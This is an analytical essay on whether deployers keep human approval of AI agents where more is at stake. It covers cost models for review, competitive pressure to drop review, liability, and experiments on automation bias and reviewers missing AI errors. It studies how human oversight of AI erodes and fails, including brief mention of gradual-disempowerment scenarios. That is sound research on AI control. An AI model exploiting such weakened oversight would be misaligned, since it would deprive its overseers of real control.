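# Whether buyers keep tighter human control over AI agents when more is at stake

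## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. The buyer, called the "deployer" in many laws, is the organisation or person who puts an agent to use and decides how much it may do before a person has to agree. Little is at stake when an agent renames files in a shared folder, because a bad file name takes a minute to fix. An agent that can send wire transfers from the company's account can lose a lot of money through one mistake, and the company may never get it back. It seems natural to expect the buyer to leave the file agent alone and require a person to approve the transfers.

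Some optimists about AI risk rely heavily on that expectation. If buyers keep tighter control where more is at stake, self-interest will lead banks, hospitals and grid operators to keep people in charge of the most dangerous decisions. This is one of the more reassuring arguments about advanced AI, and it is much weaker if buyers don't keep tighter control or stop doing so after a few years.

### The argument from self-interest

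The best-known version of the claim is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. They think that market forces will produce most of this control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and that regulation can and should help.

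Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview rather than to defend a single proposition, so the steps of the reasoning lie scattered through the essay. Put in order, they come to something like this:

1. The higher the stakes, the more an error costs the buyer.
2. The buyer knows this, or finds out early enough to act on it.
3. Human control makes errors rarer or less harmful.
4. So buyers will pay more for control, in wages and delay, where the stakes are higher.
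5. Sellers who want those buyers will have to supply AI that people can control.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly open about how the premises can fail. One way is that the buyer doesn't bear the harm from an error. Where firms could push the cost of accidents onto other people, they competed by cutting back on safety, and the essay lists American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines among the cases. They say this ended when regulation made the firms pay. The premises can also fail when nobody can trace the harm to its cause. Tracing it is fairly easy after a car crash but very hard with social media feeds, where they concede that market forces were arguably not enough.

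Their main example of safety helping a business is self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the field, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which were less cautious, fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute these outcomes to how cautious each company was. But they also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, which a regulator took away. The case is therefore at least as good evidence that law makes companies careful as that self-interest does.

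What counts as evidence also depends on what "control" means. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in a person approving every action. In most settings, they think, the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins the business. They prefer audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and giving each system only the access it needs. The disappearance of approval prompts would therefore not refute their view by itself, because it would depend on what replaced the prompts. It would be much stronger evidence against the simpler and more popular version of the claim, in which a person keeps approving dangerous actions.

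The same school has since restated its position for a period of faster progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will still determine how fast society changes. They want other defences in addition to alignment, the work of getting AI to act as people intend. Much therefore depends on how institutions, including buyers, handle systems much stronger than those of 2025.

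### The argument from competition

The opposing view is that buyers will gradually give up control because their rivals do. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes an explicitly hypothetical scenario in which people check AI output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, firms drop the checks to save effort. Later they give their AIs vague, open-ended goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to give up control lose to their competitors.

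Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a company that keeps strict human oversight would probably be at a significant competitive disadvantage, and might even become uncompetitive. They add that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it, even when they want to. They also argue that once a firm expects to automate a task, it has less reason to train people in it. That presumably leaves fewer people able to judge whether the agent did the task well.

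These are forecasts, and they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like these for taking that progress for granted. If progress stalled, much of the pressure on buyers would presumably stall too.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a system must prove itself in less critical settings before anyone gives it consequential decisions. This implies that buyers will loosen control over a system that has done well for a while, as they do in Hendrycks's story. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides expect industries to hand tasks to AI slowly, as they become convinced it is reliable enough, at least until AI can do virtually everything people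 can.

Whether that conviction will be justified therefore matters a great deal. A clean record is good evidence against common mistakes but poor evidence against rare ones. After 1,000 transfers without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 (the usual 95% upper bound, which assumes that future transfers resemble past ones). That rate is fine for file names but could be ruinous for large payments, so a buyer who relaxes control over large payments at that point does so too early.

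### How much control, and over what

Engineers have graded automation for a long time. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles from a distance, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from there to today's scales for AI agents. Four rungs are enough for most purposes, and the wire transfer illustrates all of them:

- AI that only recommends: the agent suggests paying an invoice, and an employee makes the payment.
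- Prior approval, often called "human in the loop": the agent prepares the transfer, and nothing moves until a person agrees.
- Monitoring, or "human on the loop": the agent sends transfers by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Full autonomy: the transfer goes out with nobody approving it or watching at the time, even if an accountant reads the log next month.

Real products blur these rungs. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, so most of the agent's actions need no approval. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may be bad at telling which of its actions are consequential, and that a disengaged user may approve things without looking. The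 observer has activity logs and an emergency off-switch, so the same product counts as monitoring if somebody reads the logs as they come in and as full autonomy if nobody does.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since a very capable agent can still stop and ask before every step. This helps the optimists' case because it means no technical reason forces buyers to give agents more autonomy as AI improves, though buyers may still want to.

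Stakes are how much harm a wrong action can do. They depend on the size of the loss, whether it can be reversed, and who bears it. Deleting a file, for example, is a nuisance if there is a backup but may lead to a lawsuit if there isn't. The argument from self-interest implies that buyers will keep tighter control where their own losses would be larger, though its supporters usually don't spell this out. When a lender's system wrongly refuses a good applicant, the lender loses a little interest, but the applicant may lose a house. A lender that considered only its own losses would treat that as a low-stakes error.

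Stakes are also different from the chance of an error. A better agent makes fewer mistakes with wire transfers, but the transfers are as large and as hard to recall as before. A buyer who loosens control because mistakes have become rare may be acting sensibly, but has still loosened control at the same level of stakes.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about this often conflate claims that can be true independently of each other. The claim across uses is that, at any one time, higher-stakes uses of AI get more human control than lower-stakes uses. The claim over time is that human control at a given level of stakes persists as AI gets better, cheaper and more widely used. Even if both are true, the person who approves the AI's work may not catch its errors.

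The invented figures below give the share of an agent's actions that need prior approval at one imaginary company.

| Year | Renaming files (low stakes) | Emailing customers (medium) | Sending wire transfers (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 15% | 45% | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 20% | 55% |
| 4 | 1% | 6% | 25% |

The claim across uses holds in every row. Anyone who surveyed the company in a single year would correctly find that it controls riskier work more tightly. But control loosens in every column, and by year 4 a wire transfer is less likely to need approval than a file name was in year 1. A single-year survey, however good, cannot distinguish this company from one whose numbers stay the same over time.

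Averages can mislead in the other direction. Suppose that in year 1 the company's agents take 900 low-stakes actions and 100 high-stakes ones. At the rates in the table, 455 of the 1,000 need approval. In year 2 the company trusts its agents with more high-stakes work. They take 300 low-stakes actions and 700 high-stakes ones, and 605 of the 1,000 need approval. The overall rate has risen from about 46% to about 61%, although the company has relaxed its rules for both kinds of work.

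The table does not measure whether approval works. It counts an employee who approves every transfer within two seconds the same as one who phones the supplier to check the account number.

### Caution that never shows up as approval

A buyer who is worried enough may not use AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them (who might reoffend, which child is at risk), and report that most applications still run on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, which they say regulation often enforces. One of their examples is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that reads about this and buys nothing is being cautious, but it has no approval rate to measure, so any study of how buyers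 supervise their AI leaves it out. The high-stakes group then includes only buyers who were willing to go ahead, and the study will probably understate how careful buyers are as a whole.

The statistics can mislead again when a cautious buyer later adopts AI. Suppose a bank's staff make every transfer by hand, and the next year an agent prepares the transfers and the staff approve them. The number of human approvals of AI actions rises from zero to thousands, even though people have less control over transfers than before. A company can also adopt AI partway, by letting an agent read invoices but never connecting it to the payment system, which is strong control that involves no approval prompts.

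Official caution may also hide informal use. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, criticizes them for looking only at the most conservative institutions and argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. Those doctors still made the clinical decisions themselves, which puts this use on the lowest rung of the ladder, but a researcher who asked the hospitals for their approval procedures would have missed it.

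### What each kind of evidence can show

A cost model can show when a rational buyer would pay for human approval, given the cost of an error and of a reviewer's time. Real buyers may not know those costs, or may ignore them. Experiments are better for establishing cause and effect, because a researcher can raise the stakes and keep everything else the same. But participants usually have little to lose and leave after an hour, so their situation is very different from that of a compliance officer in a third year of approving the same agent's payments.

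Usage records from AI companies show what people do rather than what they say they do, but each company sees only its own customers and usually has to infer the stakes from what passes through its system. Surveys can reach firms that publish nothing, but the manager who responds may describe the official policy without knowing that engineers have switched off the approval prompts.

When a bank keeps a person on a decision because a statute requires one, we can't tell what the bank would have chosen on its own. The most informative cases are therefore buyers who keep more human control than the law requires, and industries where the law requires none. The histories of particular industries are the best test of the claim over time, because some, such as lending, were automating decisions long before anyone sold AI agents. But each industry is a single case with its own laws and historical accidents,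 and a credit-scoring formula that only produces scores is much easier to supervise than an agent that can act.

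## A simple model of when human approval pays

Suppose an agent has prepared a wire transfer, and the buyer must decide whether an employee has to approve it before the money moves. Approval costs something every time, but it saves something only when the transfer is wrong and the employee notices. Five quantities are enough to compare the two:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
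- L, what the buyer loses when a wrong action goes through
- c, the cost of the review
- w, the cost of the delay

Without approval, the buyer loses p × L on average. With approval, the buyer pays c + w and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, which adds p × (1 − d) × L. Approval is therefore cheaper when

p × d × L > c + w

and the stake above which it pays is

L* = (c + w) / (p × d).

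Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for deciding which machine-read invoices and bank statements a person should look at. The rule has no separate term for delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $5 and the delay costs another $5. The agent gets 2% of transfers wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those errors, or 1% of all transfers. Then L* is $10 / 0.01, or $1,000. A sensible buyer requires approval for transfers above $1,000 and lets smaller ones through without it. Self-interest alone would therefore lead buyers to keep tighter control over uses where more is at stake.

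The claim over time does much worse. Here is what happens when one quantity changes and the rest stay as they were:

| Change | Approval pays above |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| The agent errs 0.1% of the time instead of 2% | $20,000 |
| The reviewer catches 10% of errors instead of 50% | $5,000 |
| Delay costs $45 instead of $5, because rivals are faster | $5,000 |
| The buyer bears only a quarter of the loss | $4,000 (total loss) |

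A $3,000 transfer needs approval in the first row but in none of the others. So better AI, tired reviewers, faster rivals and losses that fall on other people each loosen control at the same stakes, even if all buyers are rational.

This loosening is more worrying when the reviewer gets worse than when the agent improves. When the agent improves, the average loss on the largest unreviewed transfer stays at $20 (2% of $1,000, or 0.1% of $20,000). The buyer isn't being careless, although the largest possible unreviewed mistake is now twenty times as large. When the reviewer gets worse, that average loss rises from $20 to $100. The buyer drops approval because it has stopped working, even though the agent is no safer.

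p and d may also fall together. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with AI output in fields where errors are very costly, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so a more accurate system can be harder to check. If p falls to 0.1% and this lowers d to 10%, approval pays only above $100,000.

### Shorter reviews, partial reviews and no AI at all

The formula treats d as fixed, but a reviewer can spend one minute or ten on a check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise total time, including time spent later on missed errors. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix and 600 to deal with if it slips through. Checking is then not worth the time if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, errors slip through in about 0.85% of drafts however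 good the AI is, because the worker spends less time checking better drafts. If the error rate falls from 6% to 1%, the best checking time falls from almost ten minutes to less than one. A company that required approval for everything throughout would see a stable approval rate even as checks got shorter.

Buyers can also review a sample of an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from an all-or-nothing rule like the one above, then assumes that errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. Under that assumption, some review pays even at low stakes. In one example, an unreviewed action does harm worth about a third of the cost of a review, but the cheapest policy is still to review about a fifth of actions.

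Buyers can also leave the job to people. Suppose the agent saves $30 per transfer compared with doing it by hand, and ignore the mistakes people make by hand. With the original numbers, full autonomy is cheapest up to $1,000, approval is cheapest between $1,000 and $2,000, and doing the transfer by hand is cheapest above $2,000. If the agent's error rate then falls to 0.1%, approval is cheapest between $20,000 and $40,000. People now have less control over both a $1,500 transfer and a $30,000 one. The agent makes the $1,500 transfer without a person's approval. An employee used to make the $30,000 transfer by hand, but now the agent prepares it and a person approves it.

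If approval costs more than the $30 the agent saves, approval is never the best choice, whatever the stakes. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues similarly that in regulated firms, the cost of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Pulling fields out of a form is easy to check, so a tool pays for itself even if a person reviews everything. Work that is mostly judgement can take almost as long to check as to do.

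### When a rival drops review

So far, the cost of delay has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on how fast competitors' service is, since customers who have never seen a faster service don't mind waiting.

In this example, two freight brokers use AI agents to book shipments. Each broker earns $100 per booking before errors and review, and a wrong booking costs it $3,000. The error and catch rates are the same as before, so errors cost $60 per booking without review and $30 with it. Review and delay cost $10 if both brokers review. If only one does, its delay cost rises by $40 to $45, because its customers can get a faster answer from the other broker. The result depends on how large the loss is and on whether the faster broker gains the $40 that the slower one loses. The table shows one broker's profit per booking, and the other's is the same with the roles reversed.

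| Situation | Both review | Only this broker reviews | Only the rival reviews | Neither reviews | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 loss, customers move to the faster broker | $60 | $20 | $80 | $40 | Neither reviews |
| $3,000 loss, the slower broker keeps its customers with discounts | $60 | $20 | $40 | $40 | Both review, or neither does |
| $500 loss, customers move | $85 | $45 | $130 | $90 | Neither reviews |
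| $6,000 loss, customers move | $30 | −$10 | $20 | −$20 | Both review |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A broker earns $20 more by dropping review whatever its rival does, so both drop it and each earns $40 instead of $60. With discounts, a broker drops review only if its rival does, which is a coordination problem that a credible industry agreement could solve. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) draws the same distinction for firms that replace workers with AI, and argues that in a prisoner's dilemma no firm has a reason to hold back, even if all of them agree that restraint would raise their profits.

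With a $500 loss, both brokers are better off without review, so there is no dilemma. Game theorists call this payoff order a deadlock, and it can occur in games meant to represent a dangerous race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players only 1. However, unsafe players also risk losing everything at the end. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Both players are therefore better off playing safe only if the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%.

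At $6,000 both brokers keep reviewing, even though each could take the other's customers by stopping, because the prize of $40 per booking raises the threshold for review only from $1,000 to $5,000. This is a problem for the argument from competition. With these error and catch rates, speed would have to be worth almost $10,000 per action before competition ended the review of actions that could cost the buyer $1 million. Hendrycks, or Kulveit and colleagues, could reply that AI will become much more reliable, or that speed really will be worth that much. Either may well be true, but the existence of competition isn't enough to show it.

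Self-interest can restrain even firms in a race if a disaster would hit them too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop a technology such as AI, and a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. When the companies are level, both pause unless their capabilities are too far ahead of safety, in which case both race. But these companies are developers rather than buyers. Most errors by a buyer's agent won't destroy the buyer's whole industry, and often much of the loss falls on somebody else.

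### Who pays for the error

If the buyer bears a quarter of the loss, the total loss has to reach $4,000 before approval is worth $10 to it. For losses between $1,000 and $4,000, approval would save people more than it costs, but a rational buyer skips it. Economists call the part of the loss that others bear an externality. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a model of AI agents around this problem. In the model, firms spend more on checking when they are liable for more of the harm, and less when the agents are better aligned. If firms bear almost none of the harm, they spend only the minimum on checking.

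*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows that buyers don't necessarily check too little. In its model, firms can pay for verification that makes their agents less inclined to neglect useful work. When every firm verifies more, production expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. Without any danger of a loss common to all firms, people would be slightly better off with a little less verification. With such a danger, they could be better off with either more or less, because each firm ignores its own contribution to the common risk. In that case, moving a little money from AI capacity into verification does help.

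Liability law is meant to make the buyer's loss equal to the total loss, but a company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000. For an agent that errs once in 10,000 actions, the formula gives an L* of $200,000. A buyer with only $30,000 to lose will therefore never find approval worthwhile, however much harm the agent could do. Shavell (2005) analysed requirements to hold a minimum of assets or insurance, which are intended to address this problem.

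The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, the buyer pays for every error, so review saves p × d × L. Under a negligence rule, a buyer who took proper care pays nothing, which Shavell finds gives people with few assets a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does. But if a court accepts human approval as proper care, review saves the buyer p × L, and approval in the worked example pays when L exceeds $500 instead of $1,000. Because this saving doesn't depend on the catch rate, the buyer has a good reason to employ a reviewer but no reason to care whether the reviewer catches errors, unless the court considers that too.

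Insurance replaces a large uncertain loss with a premium. Shavell showed that this weakens the incentive to be careful unless the insurer can observe how careful the policyholder is and set the premium accordingly. An insurer can probably confirm that the payment software has an approval step, but it will have much more trouble finding out whether anyone reads what they approve.

Penalties raise L directly. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) attributes lawyers' continued checking of AI-written briefs to the sanctions that courts impose for invented citations. A law can also require approval. Such a law would raise profits from $40 to $60 for each broker in the top row of the table, and they might even lobby for it. In the $500 case it would cost each of them $5 per booking. But requiring a review doesn't fix d, and a buyer who doesn't want the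 review will try to spend as little on it as possible.

The same problem exists inside the firm. Suppose a missed error costs the company $10,000, but the employee who approved it loses only the equivalent of $200, through a smaller bonus or embarrassment. A proper check then saves the employee $2 on average. If the effort of checking feels as bad as losing $5, the employee will click "approve" without looking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows formally that workers who weigh their own effort and losses in this way can leave their institution worse off than it was without AI, even when they have no biases and judge the AI's accuracy correctly.

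### Where the assumptions fail

Average losses are a reasonable guide for a bank that makes thousands of similar payments, but a poor one for a rare catastrophe. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 million loss, a $10 review that catches half of such errors saves $50 on average, so it is worth paying for. For a company worth $5 million, the same review saves only $2.50, because the company can't lose more than it has. Owners who badly want to avoid bankruptcy may pay for review anyway, but the model can't be used to estimate how many would.

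**Buyers who don't know p.** A buyer usually has to estimate the error rate from a clean record. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 error-free audited drafts to be 95% confident that the rate is below the 0.85% in the example. For the wire transfers, the required number grows in proportion to the stakes, from about 3,000 clean audits to justify dropping approval at $20,000 to about 150,000 at $1 million, even if the audits catch every error. This is one of the better arguments for the optimists, because buyers who insisted on such evidence would be very slow to give up control over their largest transactions.

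They may not insist on it, and misplaced trust wastes time and lets errors through. When the worker in Lijo's model believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is, each task appears to take about 12 minutes less but actually takes 33.5 minutes more once the missed errors are counted. Believing the AI is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI checked another's financial briefs. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the checker examined seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

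**Errors shared by many copies.** Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each send a $900 payment, and nobody reviews the payments because each is below the threshold. If errors are independent and affect 2% of payments, about 20 payments go wrong and the buyer loses around $18,000. If all the copies share a flaw that shows up on 2% of days, the buyer usually loses nothing and occasionally loses $900,000. The average loss is the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same result for each payment, even though a shared flaw means the buyer is in effect making one $900,000 decision.

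Reviewing a sample works well when errors are shared. A buyer could hold the whole batch while people check five payments. If each check has an independent 50% chance of revealing the flaw, the five checks will find it 97% of the time. This saves about $17,400 a day on average and costs about $5,000, nearly all of it from the delay. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for the audits and automatic stops that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, provided that someone checks before the payments go out.

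Using several different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found the same link between capability and similar errors in the trading decisions of seven models. Averaging the decisions of any number of these models would remove only about half the variation that the price gap didn't explain. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

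This matters for buyers who want to replace the human reviewer with a second AI. The second AI costs almost nothing, so even a poor one is worth having. But suppose the buyer believes it catches 60% of errors. That would leave 0.8% of transfers wrong and raise the threshold for human approval to $2,500. If the two models mostly miss the same errors and the second actually catches only 10%, the right threshold is about $1,100. The buyer would then send transfers between $1,100 and $2,500 without the human approval they should have had. Catalini and colleagues warn of this false confidence.

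A single failure can also hit many buyers at once, as has already happened with ordinary software. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could measure. A hospital that weighs only its own losses has no reason to count the harm done when neighbouring hospitals fail on the same day and can't take its patients.

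**Reviewers who can't judge the action.** As d approaches zero, L* grows without limit. In the worked example, a reviewer who catches 1% of errors is worth paying for only when the stakes exceed $50,000. One who catches nothing is never worth paying for, however high the stakes. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reaches a similar result for readers of AI-written research, who either trust the AI or ignore it once verification costs too much.

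For the buyer who saves $30 per transfer, approval stops being worthwhile well before d reaches zero. If the reviewer catches 10% of errors and the agent errs 2% of the time, full autonomy is cheapest for transfers up to $1,500 and hand work is cheapest above that, so approval is never the best choice. When the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, the boundary rises to $30,000, and the buyer switches $20,000 transfers from hand work to full autonomy without ever having a person approve the agent's work.

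## Experiments on when people want control and whether it works

The cost model assumes that buyers respond to the stakes, but it doesn't specify how often reviewers catch wrong actions. Experimenters have studied both. People seem to delegate less to machines when more is at stake, though the effect is modest and some studies don't find it. People who keep control miss many errors.

### Higher stakes, less delegation

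Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, had 143 German students imagine running a business and choose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide its service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and they earned €4 if the service succeeded, so the algorithm was always the better bet. Only the service varied between students. Those whose business drove passengers, read MRI scans or assessed criminal case files were less likely to choose the algorithm (50.7%) than those whose business matched dates, picked recipes or forecast the weather (70.8%, p = 0.014).

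The students stood to win the same €4 whatever the service, so self-interest can't explain the difference. Those who chose the experts gave up €0.40 on average, apparently because they disliked the idea of a machine making a grave mistake. This partly supports the optimists, because the students seemed to care about harm to other people, which a buyer in the cost model ignores. But their caution made mistakes more likely, and a hospital that chose this way would misread more scans.

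The services also differ in ways other than seriousness, such as familiarity. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of splitting the six services into two groups of three, and only the split by seriousness gave a significant difference. They also review two earlier studies with conflicting results. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that distrust of algorithms depends on the context, while Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova found no effect when they made the consequences of an algorithm's error worse. Neither study paid people for good results.

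The students made their choices in 2020, before chatbots were common. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether money changes how people use a language model. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI, whose answers were nearly always wrong. When participants earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they asked the AI about 4.9 times on average, compared with 5.4 when no money was at stake. In a second experiment, which reminded them of the money before every question, requests fell from 5.3 to 4.5.

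Stakes reduced reliance on the AI, but people still consulted it on about three quarters of the questions or more. In the second experiment, people with money at stake got 16% of answers right when they had access to the AI and 27% when they didn't. Those with access declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Ten cents is very little money, and larger sums might have had a larger effect.

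*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found, by contrast, that people accepted wrong advice from an AI more often when more was at stake. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the other, the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50 but easier to lose. The second group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate overall. However, both groups rated the task as equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher. With so few participants, this is weaker evidence than that of Marcoccia and colleagues, who found that higher stakes raised accuracy from 7% to 14% even when the AI's wrong answer appeared automatically. But Johnson's AI was usually right, as a product that a company buys would be.

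Beliefs about an AI's accuracy matter more than stakes for how control changes over time. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought the AI more likely to be correct were much more likely to hand a decision over to it. They also updated their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. If buyers behave similarly, they will loosen control as an AI builds a good record, but more slowly than the record justifies.

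Students in these experiments decide alone in a few minutes, while a bank has committees and lawyers and can run a pilot before it commits. Even if higher stakes make a student more cautious, the effect may not persist when a bank discusses its budget. None of these experiments asked people to set rules for an agent, such as which of its actions need approval and for how long.

### How often reviewers catch a wrong answer

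Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
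|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is roughly the catch rate in the cost model. The wire-transfer example used an assumed catch rate of 50%, slightly better than the most experienced radiologists managed. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate of about 20%, approval would be worth its cost only for transfers above $2,500, instead of $1,000.

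*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures don't carry over directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The study also compared right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so it can't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made without advice.

A newer experiment fills both gaps. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, so the tool led them to miss cancers that they could find by themselves. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less.

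False alarms did not cause the same damage. On healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, the readers were right 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. They could look at a flagged spot and dismiss it, but when the tool missed a cancer, it marked no spot for them to check. If the same is true of agents, an employee may well question a strange payment the agent proposes, but is less likely to notice that the agent has not mentioned a supplier's new bank details.

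Inexperienced readers may not be able to dismiss false alarms either. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked scans for weak spots in brain arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

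Some errors are hard to see one case at a time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

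The participants rejected almost half of the recommendations, but they were no more likely to reject the discriminatory ones. This may be because discrimination is hard to see in a single rejection and shows only across hundreds of decisions. According to the European Commission's summary, using the fair AI did make decisions less gender-biased, although the participants' own biases still affected them.

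### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Reviewers may also try less hard when the AI is more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each and paid them a bonus for accuracy. Some had no AI, and the others had one they knew was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each résumé. Those with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds, while those with the 85% AI spent no longer than those without AI.

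In Dell'Acqua's model, people check only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt, because checking takes effort. Lijo's model, in which a worker spends less time checking better drafts, has much the same mechanism.

Dell'Acqua's better-known conclusion, that recruiters made better decisions with the worse AI, rests on thin evidence. Recruiters were correct about 75.4% of the time with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was borderline significant only on a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result for time and effort. Collins also points out that the 85% AI would have done far better without a recruiter.

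*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The first two rows below come from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, and the others come from Dell'Acqua.

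| Task | AI alone | People alone | People using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Judging résumés, weaker AI | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| Judging résumés, stronger AI | 85% | 72% | 74% |
| Judging résumés, flawless AI | 100% | 72% | 85% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it when it is right. To get from 85% down to 74%, the recruiters must have overturned correct recommendations on at least a tenth of the résumés. AI has improved a lot since mid-2023, so presumably more tasks now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

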